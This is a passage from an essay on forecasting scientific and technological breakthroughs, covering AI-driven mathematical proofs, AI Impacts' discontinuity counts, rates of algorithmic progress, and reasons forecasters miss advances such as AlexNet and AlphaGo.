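The new rate applies only to some problems. In the slides for *Math 2.0*, an October talk, Tao (2026) writes that AI labs made mathematics a priority because proofs are easy to check, need no experiments, and come with a large digital literature to learn from. He describes a shift from scarce proofs to abundant ones, but adds that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after huge computing effort. Bloom's list still had 652 open problems when Quanta Magazine counted them. A forecaster who went from predicting "1% a year" to predicting that every problem will soon be solved would be repeating the old mistake, using a more recent and much shorter record.

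### P versus NP after the proof

Mowshowitz reports that in response to the Riemann proof, real-money markets raised the chance of P versus NP being resolved before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. With 37 days left in 2026, they also put the chance of a resolution before 2027 at 16%. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low. He also thought that 16% was too high and that the prices for 2029 and later were too low given the others.

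Some specialists changed their minds over a longer period. Forgacs reports in a Slovak blog post, *AI, kvantové počítače a budúcnosť krypta*, that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in June 2026 that he did not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime. By November his colleague Scott Aaronson was saying that one was not far off. Forgacs also reports that Claude proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic cousin of P ≠ NP, on 24 November. Most researchers expect P ≠ NP, including 99% of the experts in a 2019 poll, but the markets pay out for a proof in either direction. Analysts quoted in The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026) noted on 27 November that the problem was still unsolved.

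The two Millennium solutions give a rough check on the market price, which puts the chance that P versus NP is resolved before 2028 at just above 50%. At a rate of 29% a year, the chance would be 27%, and the 80% confidence range for the rate gives 8% to 57%. The market price is therefore near the top of that range, even assuming that P versus NP is no harder for AI than the problems it has already solved. At the human rate of 1% a year, the chance would be about 1%.

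The market prices are also hard to reconcile. If every 37-day period carried the same 16% chance, the total chance before 2028 would be about 85%, well above the price traders were paying. Both prices can be right only if the chance is highest in the first few weeks, as it would be if a company had a proof it had not yet announced.

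## How often a jump breaks steady technological progress

Forecasters misjudged the Riemann hypothesis because they relied on a rate of solution that had long held steady and then changed. *Trend extrapolation*, forecasting by extending a measured line of past progress, carries a similar risk. A new gun, bridge or algorithm may be so far above the line that the line was no use for predicting when it would arrive. Researchers have counted such cases in engineering and computing, and their counts show roughly how often trend extrapolation fails.

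### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) defines a *discontinuity* as abrupt progress far above what people would have expected from the earlier trend. It measures the size of a discontinuity in years. In its invented example, records had been rising by 2 units a year, and the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new machine then reaches 800. At the old pace, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of 5, so the machine is 95 years early.

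AI Impacts recorded every jump worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and called those worth more than a hundred years "large". Some apparent jumps only reflect sparse or noisy data, so a researcher also judged whether each one clearly departed from an established trend. AI Impacts called those that did "robust".

The method counts only progress that arrives earlier than expected from the trend. AI Impacts (2019) explains that if a century passes without progress and then all the expected progress arrives at once, the jump does not count. But a forecaster who extended the trend through that century would have been wrong nearly the whole time.

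The size of a jump, measured in years of earlier progress, also depends on how the researcher extends the past trend. In the thousand years or so before 1945, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Based on these round numbers, the jump equals about 5,600 years of earlier progress if power had been growing by a fixed percentage a year (about 7,000 using AI Impacts' fuller data), but three million years if it had been growing by a fixed amount.

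Nuclear weapons are far off the trend whether growth is assumed to be steady or accelerating, but other cases depend more on that assumption. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a steady growth trend. However, growth in the size of warships had been accelerating, and on a curve that accelerates in the same way, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

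### Ten events that broke a trend by a century

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps worth more than ten years of progress. Of these, 39 were large, but only 20 were robust, and 14 were both. Those 14 came from just ten events, because one event can break several trends at once. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

| Event | Date | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
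|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
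| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

An invention's fame doesn't reliably predict whether it appears in such a table. Penicillin did not cause a ten-year jump in the decline of American syphilis deaths, which were already falling quickly. The Paris Gun does appear, although it was inaccurate, fired a small shell and was built mainly to frighten Parisians.

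Four of the ten events involved crossing the Atlantic, and at least two of them show how gradual progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes became faster year by year after 1903, but none could set an Atlantic record until one could fly the whole distance. The first to do so, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Rockets followed the same pattern, since a missile cannot coast across an ocean unless it is already moving extremely fast. Grace suggests that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the jump of 1957. A forecaster who tracked only aeroplanes, which then held the record, would have missed it.

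Jumps were most common in features that were not the main point of the product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps worth more than ten years of progress, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had a jump worth a century of progress. This is mildly reassuring for anyone extrapolating a measure that people are working hard to improve, although six trends is a very small sample.

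The study included two trends from AI, and neither had a ten-year jump. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and the largest departure from the trend that anyone noticed was about four years. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and made the method popular, was only a few years ahead of its trend. But that trend was based on just two earlier years of the contest, so a larger jump could hardly have shown up.

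### A less selective sample

AI Impacts found a large and robust discontinuity in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%. It was looking for jumps. It gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt change from social media, a bounty and image searches for steep graphs, then pursued the promising ones. Its figures therefore do not show how common jumps are in technology generally, and AI Impacts treats them as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

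Nuño Sempere looked for a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their jumps. After reading briefly about each, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50, or 24%, had a big discontinuity. Sempere guessed that a third of those twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 in 50, or 8%.

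That guess may be too low. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the two projects had eight technologies in common, and that AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three of them. But the researcher also said Sempere's list might exaggerate the rate, because some entries are as broad as robotics, and a broad field will probably contain a jump somewhere even if jumps on any particular measure are rare. When Sempere compared broad entries with narrow ones, 24% of each had a big jump, but the groups were small. Sempere also suspected that an interest in discontinuities had made them easier to see.

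Another critic objected to the whole exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight researchers can find some measure on which almost anything looks smooth. To this critic, what matters is whether the people affected had time to react. European ships may have grown gradually on a graph, but people in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns did not experience the change as gradual. The objection is sound if the question is how disruptive a technology will be. It is weaker if a forecaster wants to date a milestone on a stated measure, because the date then comes from the trend in that measure.

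### Algorithms improve in steps

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem, and better algorithms let a computer do more with the same hardware. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They sorted the algorithms into 113 families, each for solving one problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if the work it needed in the worst case grew more slowly with the size of the input than it did for earlier ones.

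By that test, the average family improved 1.44 times after its first algorithm appeared. Just under half the families gained little or no speed, even on very large inputs. But 14% gained more than 1,000% a year on average, because researchers found practical methods for problems that had previously required an impossible amount of work.

The maximum subarray problem, which is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum, shows how uneven the intervals between jumps can be. In 1977 the first method needed about n³ operations for a list of n numbers. Within two years researchers had reduced this to n² and then to n log n, and in 1982 Kadane reduced it to n. For a list of a million numbers, the three steps reduced the work by factors of about a million, 50,000 and 20. No further improvement is possible on this measure, because any method must read the whole list, so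 extending the trend from those five years would have wrongly predicted more gains over the next forty.

Other problems went much longer without a large improvement. Between 1940 and 2019, a problem whose best algorithm took n³ operations had a 1.55% chance per year of getting one that took n². The chance of going from n² to n was 0.5% per year. At constant rates, the average waits would be about 65 and 200 years.

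In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families already known, but the share fell in later decades. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) found that more than three-quarters of the problems already had algorithms very close to the best possible. Much of the slowdown may therefore have occurred because little room for improvement remained. A proven limit shows forecasters where a trend must end, but few areas of technology have one.

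An average rate can hide large, infrequent jumps. A single million-fold improvement in fifty years averages out to 32% a year, although no year's improvement was close to 32%. Sherry and Thompson contrast such jumps with the smooth improvement of computer hardware.

The size of an improvement can also depend on the size of the task. Better algorithms for nearest-neighbour search, which finds the closest match to an item in a collection, gave a 15-fold gain on 100 items and about a four-million-fold gain on 100 million items. A similar effect of task size may explain why progress in AI has looked so smooth.

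### One invention behind a smooth curve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, gave a central estimate that better methods had cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of about 3 a year, and by a factor of about 22,000 from 2012 to 2023. The yearly rate suggests a steady supply of new ideas.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for those ideas by changing components of small models one at a time. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The separate gains would multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold one.

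They found much larger gains when they compared models at different scales. After 2017, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer's advantage grew with computation, from about 8-fold to 29-fold at two points within the experiments, then to about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and, by extrapolation, 352-fold at 2023 budgets. A better way of dividing the computing budget between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

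Together, these factors raise efficiency by a factor of about 3,360. Because efficiency gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them by their logarithms. On that scale, the switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the two largest innovations together account for 88%.

One invention can therefore produce years of apparently steady progress. Computing budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and each increase got more out of the same design. Gundlach and colleagues measured a series of ever-larger modern models and found that efficiency rose by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster could successfully extend the LSTM-based trend for years without any new invention, until budgets stopped growing and the trend flattened.

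The evidence for this account is suggestive but limited. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the figures for 2023 require an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues had earlier found little evidence in historical data that gains depended on scale in this way. In Epoch AI's 2026 reply, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gave the new explanation considerable weight but objected to the extrapolation and argued that better training data also mattered a great deal.

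*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 study by Patel and Han, supports Ho on data. They trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold, and better designs raised it 3.7-fold. The comparison starts after the Transformer arrived, so the modest gain from later designs also fits what Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han caution that better data may matter less for large models.

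Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the effect of scale. They credited mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, with a fixed twofold gain. Two other studies put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold at large budgets, and both found that it grows with scale. Forethought does not conclude that progress must slow if budgets stop growing, because past rates may be a poor guide to that situation. One reason, given in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is that researchers may have developed methods suited to large budgets because budgets were growing, and might look for different methods if budgets were fixed.

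### Do breakthroughs come in clusters?

If breakthroughs come in clusters, a recent one might be a sign that more are coming. In 1975 the economist Gerhard Mensch argued that businesses neglect radical innovations in good times and adopt them when falling profits leave no alternative. Others looked for clusters about fifty years apart. People usually credit the idea of such clusters to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, but Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, doubts that Schumpeter would have agreed with it.

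Silverberg and Bart Verspagen tested the dates of basic innovations against a *Poisson process*, in which events occur independently at a given rate. If the rate is constant, the waits between events follow the exponential distribution described earlier. They also let the rate change over time, because innovations become more frequent in the historical lists. Silverberg and a colleague had earlier estimated that the rate rises by 0.5% to 1% a year. At that pace it doubles in 70 to 140 years, so the increase makes little difference to a ten-year forecast.

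In a Poisson process, the variance of the yearly counts, a measure of their spread, equals their average. The innovation counts varied more than this even after allowing for the drift, so some clustering was real. But Silverberg and Verspagen found no regular interval between the clusters and no sign that one burst of innovation set off another. Their paper, *Breaking the waves* (2000), concludes that economists who explained long economic waves by clusters of innovations had claimed more than the statistical evidence supported.

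By contrast, *Cycles in basic innovations* (De Groot and Franses, 2005) fitted regular cycles to the yearly counts from 1764 to 1976 and found evidence for cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. This is weak support for predicting the next peak, because the period contains only three and a half 61-year cycles and a curve made of five cycles can fit a lot of noise. Both tests also depend on lists that experts compiled largely by judgement, and other experts dispute the dates.

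Random clustering still affects a forecast. The model that Silverberg and Verspagen preferred, the negative binomial, lets the rate itself vary by chance. If the average number of breakthroughs in a period is m, the chance of seeing none is

P(none) = (1 + m/k)^(−k),

where a smaller k means stronger clustering and the variance is m + m²/k. Suppose a field averages one breakthrough a decade, and clustering doubles the variance (m = 1 and k = 1). The chance of an empty decade rises from 37% to 50%, and the chance of four or more breakthroughs rises from 2% to 6%. The forecaster should expect both more droughts and more crowded decades, but has no reason to think after a drought that a cluster is due.

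Within a single trend, a jump is more informative. Fifteen of AI Impacts' 38 trends had at least one sharp change of pace, and in fourteen of those, such a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, after the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. It is compatible with Silverberg and Verspagen's result, because their lists mix unrelated industries. A new superconductor may help researchers find the next one without making a breakthrough in aviation more likely.

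### How often a smooth forecast fails

Large, robust discontinuities occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% a year in AI Impacts' trends, or 1% a decade. Sempere reached the same yearly figure for a technology chosen at random. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sempere's figure relies on the guess about how many jumps would pass the stricter test. It also uses an average wait of 88 years before a jump, which counts only technologies that have already had one.

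The average also includes long stretches of ancient history, when progress was slow and records are poor. Grace counts nine events since 1900 that produced a robust jump of at least ten years. Over 38 trends and about 115 years, that is a rate of 0.2% a year for each trend, or 2% a decade. The rate for these trends was probably somewhat higher, since some cover only part of the period and some events broke more than one trend. But AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to jump, so other trends probably jump less often. A forecaster who extends a well-established trend for ten years can therefore expect a clear upward break perhaps 1% to 4% of the time.

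A forecast that extends the past trend can be wrong by centuries when a jump comes. At least six of the ten largest jumps were 400 years or more ahead of their trends. Only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps, but they accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend.

A leap of a given size throws a forecast off by fewer years in a fast-moving field. The first nuclear weapons were about 2,250 times as powerful, weight for weight, as the best earlier explosives. Ho and colleagues estimated that the efficiency of language models triples every year. At that rate, a 2,250-fold leap equals only seven years of progress, and AI Impacts would not have counted it even as a ten-year discontinuity. AI could therefore have great leaps without any ten-year jumps, and an error of seven years could still ruin a forecast.

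Sharp changes of pace are a more common problem than isolated jumps, and 39% of AI Impacts' trends had at least one. The flight speed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year before 1956 and by 129 afterwards, so an increase that would have taken forty years at the old pace would take five at the new one. Land speed records accelerated even more sharply, but AI Impacts found no ten-year jump when it treated them as a single trend.

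Trends also stall. After the Egyptians finished their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. In computing, someone who expected the pace of the 1970s to continue would have expected most algorithm families to improve sooner than they did. The AI Impacts discontinuity study did not count stalls, so it gives no estimate of how often a smooth forecast will be too optimistic.

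Even when progress is steady, a forecaster may not know its current pace. Ho's best guess in 2026 was that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. A thousandfold gain would take ten years at the low end of that interval and less than two at the high end.

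## What keeps forecasters from seeing the next advance

Counting past jumps shows how often a trend breaks, but not why people who follow a field closely miss the next break. At least six causes can hide it. The forecaster may lack a fact that someone else already knows or that nobody has discovered yet.

### Missing parts

Suppose a new method needs three components, and the waits for them are independent and exponentially distributed, each with a mean of ten years. The wait for all three then averages 18 years, with an 80% interval of 6 to 34 years.

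Until the last part is in place, the results look equally bad whether three parts are missing or only one. But the chance of success within the next two years is 0.6% with three parts missing, 3% with two missing and 18% with one missing. Forecasters can tell these situations apart by keeping track of the parts rather than only the results, but even when one part is missing, it will still take ten years on average.

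The history of neural networks roughly fits this pattern. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*, a way to train networks with several layers. It works backwards from the network's output, calculating whether strengthening each connection would bring the answer closer to the right one. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, networks that Yann LeCun trained this way at one point read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. But they did badly on larger and more complex pictures, and by 2008 many researchers had moved on to other methods.

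The other two parts came from people who were not thinking about neural networks. In 2006 Nvidia, which makes graphics processors (GPUs) for video games, announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its chips for other calculations. Few people wanted it, and downloads fell for three years after 2009. In 2009, Fei-Fei Li's team published ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures. Li then set up a yearly contest using part of it. The 2010 winner was only slightly better than existing work, and the 2011 winner barely improved on that. Li began to wonder whether the project's critics had been right.

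AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, reports that the right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet's design differed little from that of LeCun's networks of the 1990s. But it had 60 million adjustable values, a thousand times as many as a network LeCun described in 1998, and it trained on two GPUs in under a week.

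In a prologue to a later reprint, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton explain that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and computation than anyone had in the 1980s. Many researchers had instead concluded that training a deep network from random starting values was too difficult. Tracking the parts is therefore much easier in hindsight, when researchers know what was missing. The usual list of three is also a simplification, because AlexNet relied on a simpler formula for its units, which made training several times faster, and on *dropout*, a recent technique that switches off units at random during training to make the network less likely to memorise its examples.

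AlexNet may not have been much of a jump, though. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it 3 years ahead of the contest's very short earlier trend in the raw error rate, 4 years ahead using the logarithm of that rate, and 6 years ahead using its reciprocal. Neural networks were also already working well in speech recognition. In 2009 Hinton's group used CUDA to train one to recognise speech, and the results were so good that Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's cards. Anyone who followed speech recognition as well as vision had about three years' notice that two of the parts, neural networks and GPUs, worked together.

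### Judging difficulty by today's tools

Before AlexNet, most vision researchers believed that people had to design a vision system by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. The field's leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues because a neural network offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Researchers knew from experience how hard hand design was, but that experience was a poor guide to when a breakthrough would come, because the eventual solution learned from examples.

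A main argument of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay is that forecasters make this kind of error. He writes that when prominent researchers say *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, is decades away, they usually give three reasons: they don't know how to build it with present technology, they find it very hard to get even today's results, and they see how stupid today's systems still are. All three reasons describe current tools. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it takes for anything the whole field can do with neural networks to become something one graduate student can do in a week. The most common answer was five years.

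Researchers at the frontier don't feel this improvement, because their employers pay them to work on whatever is still difficult. Their sense of difficulty stays about the same however close an advance is. Suppose experts would say "I don't see how to do it" 95% of the time when the advance is more than two years away, and 80% of the time when it is closer. A forecaster who starts with an 18% chance of an advance within two years should lower it only to 16% after hearing this. The statement is weak evidence that the advance is far off, and it gives no reason to think the advance is near. Yudkowsky points out that people also said "fifty years" when the advance really was fifty years away.

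The essay's title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks that people in such a group are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps mainly by letting everyone know it is acceptable to leave. He expects no equivalent for AGI, because people will be able to dispute any sign short of AGI itself.

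Yudkowsky describes a conference panel on which most of the researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Scores at the time were between 50% and 60%, and within months one program reached about 70%. Yudkowsky concluded that most confident forecasts of a long wait were not based on any model of progress.

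The panellists' silence doesn't prove that they lacked a good model. Even people with one might have hesitated, because answering well meant comparing many tasks and a wrong answer in public would have been embarrassing. Long-range forecasts can also be easier than short-range ones. Climate scientists can predict warming over several decades without knowing next month's weather. But that works because the weather averages out over time, which the wait for a single missing idea does not.

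Grace (2021) disagrees with Yudkowsky about how fire alarms work. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. Grace argues that people usually start to act on a danger as evidence accumulates and a few of them risk embarrassment by speaking up early. For example, scientists were already investigating damage to the ozone layer before a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, after which several countries banned the chemicals responsible.

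Grace mainly discusses when people will act, but her argument also has implications for forecasts. If evidence about AI keeps accumulating, forecasters can keep adjusting their dates. Yudkowsky accepts that more funding could be a sign that the wait is getting shorter, and a slump a sign of the opposite, but he doubts that anyone will be able to tell how much longer the wait will last.

Some improvements in tools are easy to foresee. The AlexNet paper predicted better results from faster GPUs and bigger datasets, without any new ideas. Forecasters can allow for that kind of progress, but not for a tool that nobody has thought of.

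### Results that outsiders have not heard about

The date of an advance depends on what the best-informed people know, and outsiders may not know it. DeepMind kept AlphaGo's first win over a professional quiet for three months. Outsiders who forecast during that time when a program would first beat a professional were forecasting something that had already happened. Laboratories also use models before releasing them, as OpenAI did when an internal model disproved the unit distance conjecture, so outsiders who judge by the models they can try are judging an earlier stage of the technology.

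Such secrecy matters a lot for short forecasts but very little for long ones. Suppose a breakthrough has a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, and laboratories always wait three months before announcing one. An outsider should give a 2.5% chance to an announcement in the next three months, while an insider with access to every laboratory would know whether one was coming. If no laboratory had a result yet, the insider should give a 62% chance to an announcement within ten years, and the outsider should give 63%.

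Insiders get more warning of an advance if they can see that a method works before they have finished using it. Yudkowsky notes that three months before the first chain reaction, Fermi no longer thought it was impossible or decades away, because by then he knew how to produce it. Yudkowsky thinks even people this close to the work can rarely predict timing confidently more than a year or two ahead.

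Experts in a field may also not know what the leading project is doing. Coulom wrote one of the best Go programs and still expected a ten-year wait, partly because he could not see DeepMind's work. Hassabis had access to his own company's work, and his 2025 forecast of when a Millennium problem would be solved was only about two months too early. But the solution came from OpenAI, so the forecast doesn't show that he could predict when his own company would get results.

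Secrecy cannot explain the largest errors. Keeping a result secret for three months can explain a three-month error, but Piet Hut's forecast for Go was wrong by more than eighty years. The public record may also contain strong clues to a coming advance, as it did for Go after DeepMind's 2014 paper.

### When somebody decides to try

Some advances happen only after a person or company decides to pay for them. When Li began ImageNet in 2007, a mentor said she had taken the idea "way too far". She and a graduate student, Jia Deng, calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the pictures. Then Li learned about Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online service where she could hire as many workers as she needed. This cut the time to two years, though the project nearly used up her laboratory's money, according to Understanding AI. If Li had taken her mentor's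 advice, AlexNet's makers would have had to find another large collection of pictures or wait for one.

A decision of this kind can account for most of the uncertainty about a date. Suppose any competent team could solve a problem in exactly two years, but each year there is only a 10% chance that one starts work on it. The average wait is then 12 years, with an 80% interval of 3 to 25 years. Once a team starts, the remaining wait is two years. A forecaster who doesn't know whether a team has started could easily mistake a neglected problem for a very hard one.

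Forecasts can affect these decisions. Hassabis attended the panel that Yudkowsky questioned, and Yudkowsky says everyone there knew that if they named something not quite impossible enough, Hassabis would have DeepMind do it. Yudkowsky was partly joking, but AlphaGo had shown how much difference such a decision could make.

On the other hand, a serious attempt may fail, as decades of work on fusion show. And the more groups that might try, the less any one group's decision matters. If ten teams each had the 10% chance in the example, the average wait for a start would fall to one year and the 80% interval for the solution would narrow to between 2 and 4 years. This assumes that the teams decide independently, but researchers often follow the same fashions. Most avoided neural networks at the same time, for example.

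### Misjudging which tasks are hard

People tend to assume that AI will next learn to do things that resemble what it can already do. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that this assumption has repeatedly failed. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers could do depended on whether a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Over the next decade, neural networks learned many tasks without such rules. Later in the 2010s, most successful systems learned to predict an answer from labelled examples, and the book *Prediction Machines* described AI's economic effect as cheaper prediction. AI systems then learned to write text and generate pictures. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which Erdil reprints, mentions neither programming nor mathematics.

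Economic estimates can rest on the same assumption. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. By Erdil's account, he started from estimates that language models could affect 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that automation would pay for itself in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. If costs on these tasks fall by about 15%, the overall saving is about 0.7%. The calculation covers better versions of existing systems but leaves out tasks that AI might learn to do during the decade. The estimate may still prove right, since the ten years are not over.

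Erdil accepts that extrapolating from past progress often works better for tasks AI can already do to some minimal standard. For tasks it cannot do at all, he prefers to reason from the resources the human brain uses. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so by the age of 30, after about a billion seconds, it has performed about 10^24. The largest AI training runs passed that total in about 2023. Companies also have enough data for most tasks, so he thinks they lack only a learning method as good as the brain's.

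To estimate when they might find one, Erdil assumes that the search will take more computation than AI developers have used so far, but at most 10^45 operations, his limit for what evolution could have used. He puts the total so far at between 10^26 and 10^30 operations, which leaves 15 to 19 orders of magnitude. He spreads the probability evenly over them, as Cotton-Barratt does for problems of unknown difficulty. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of those orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of 16% to 20%. Erdil halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong. He then argues that the chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher, because developers can use extra computation to make up for a worse method.

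The result depends heavily on an upper limit that nobody knows well. With a starting point of 10^30, a limit of 10^40 would raise the chance from 20% to 30%. Erdil's approach may be more useful for predicting the order in which AI masters tasks. He expects AI to find abstract reasoning easier than seeing and moving, because evolution has given people very efficient methods for those older skills. He therefore argued in March 2025 that scientific work was more exposed to automation than others thought. The mathematical results of 2026, including the Riemann proof, fit that prediction, but they also fit Tao's simpler explanation that proofs are easy to check.

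Erdil's examples are stronger evidence against judging by resemblance than against trend extrapolation. Neither Frey and Osborne nor *Prediction Machines* extrapolated a measured trend. Ng's table described AI in 2016, so its omissions are not failed forecasts.

Individual tasks can also surprise forecasters who judge difficulty correctly on average. Suppose experts expect each of ten tasks to take 20 years, and the actual waits are exponentially distributed with that average. AI will achieve the first task after two years on average, and the last after 59. Yudkowsky similarly argues that the first impressive tasks AI achieves will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He therefore thinks Deep Blue's victory taught researchers more about chess than about progress towards AGI. AlphaGo impressed him more because its methods were more general.

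### Predicting an idea without having it

A forecaster may have to solve a problem to predict exactly how somebody else will solve it. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes a 1957 preface in which the philosopher Karl Popper based a general argument on this difficulty. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods, so nobody can predict the course of history. He defended the second premise by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could anticipate it would already know it today.

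Popper admitted that this was not a proof. He later offered one, meant to show that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. In the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed the book that contained this proof and found the argument reasonable.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people don't know yet, then nobody knows it yet, but someone can still correctly guess what people will later accept as knowledge. The article also mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to make a set.

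Popper's argument applies more strongly to a forecast of a breakthrough the more of the method the forecast includes. Someone can predict a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2035 without any idea of how it will work, but predicting the particular argument that Alpöge and Claude used would have required knowing much of the proof. Other forecasts fall in between. After DeepMind's 2014 paper on Go, for example, it was easy to suggest combining its network with tree search, but that suggestion didn't include a way to make the combination fast and strong enough.

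Popper's argument also doesn't prevent people from measuring how often discoveries happen. Hisano and Sornette could estimate that about 1% of open conjectures are settled each year without knowing what any future proof would contain. Popper accepted predictions that certain developments would follow under certain conditions. His argument applies when an idea that nobody has had yet is about to change the rate of discovery. It doesn't cover what some people already know and others are about to learn, so in January 2016 DeepMind's staff could have told Kierulf exactly what he would find out about Go two weeks later.

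### What better information could remove

| Cause | What would help a forecaster | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parts | Tests of which parts exist and work together | When people will find the last part, and whether the list is complete |
| Today's tools | Trends in computation, data and known methods | Tools that nobody has invented |
| Private results | Access to unpublished results and unreleased models | Almost nothing about results that already exist |
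| Decisions about effort | News of budgets and projects under way | Decisions that nobody has made yet |
| Misjudged difficulty | Trials on tasks that AI can barely do | The difficulty of tasks that no method can yet do |
| Ideas not yet had | Past rates of discovery, for a rough range of dates | The idea itself, and so its exact date |

Full disclosure by AI companies would remove most of the uncertainty about results they already have, and some of the uncertainty about projects they have started. In the first week of September 2026, for example, news that OpenAI had put 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem would have been a good reason to expect a solution sooner. Disclosure a year earlier might not have helped, because OpenAI may not have had the plan yet.

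Disclosure would help much less with a forecast that depends on a method nobody has discovered yet. In 1901 Wilbur Wright knew about as much about flight as anyone, and no rival was hiding a working aeroplane from him. He still expected flight to be decades away.

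## Which parts of AI progress can be dated by extending a trend

People can measure how fast something is improving without knowing what the next improvement will be. A chart in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* shows the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that AI systems could complete with 80% reliability. In early 2020 that length was a few seconds, and by early 2026 it was four hours. On a logarithmic scale, the points in between lie close to a straight line. Extending that line didn't require knowing the methods behind the later points, which nobody in 2020 could have described.

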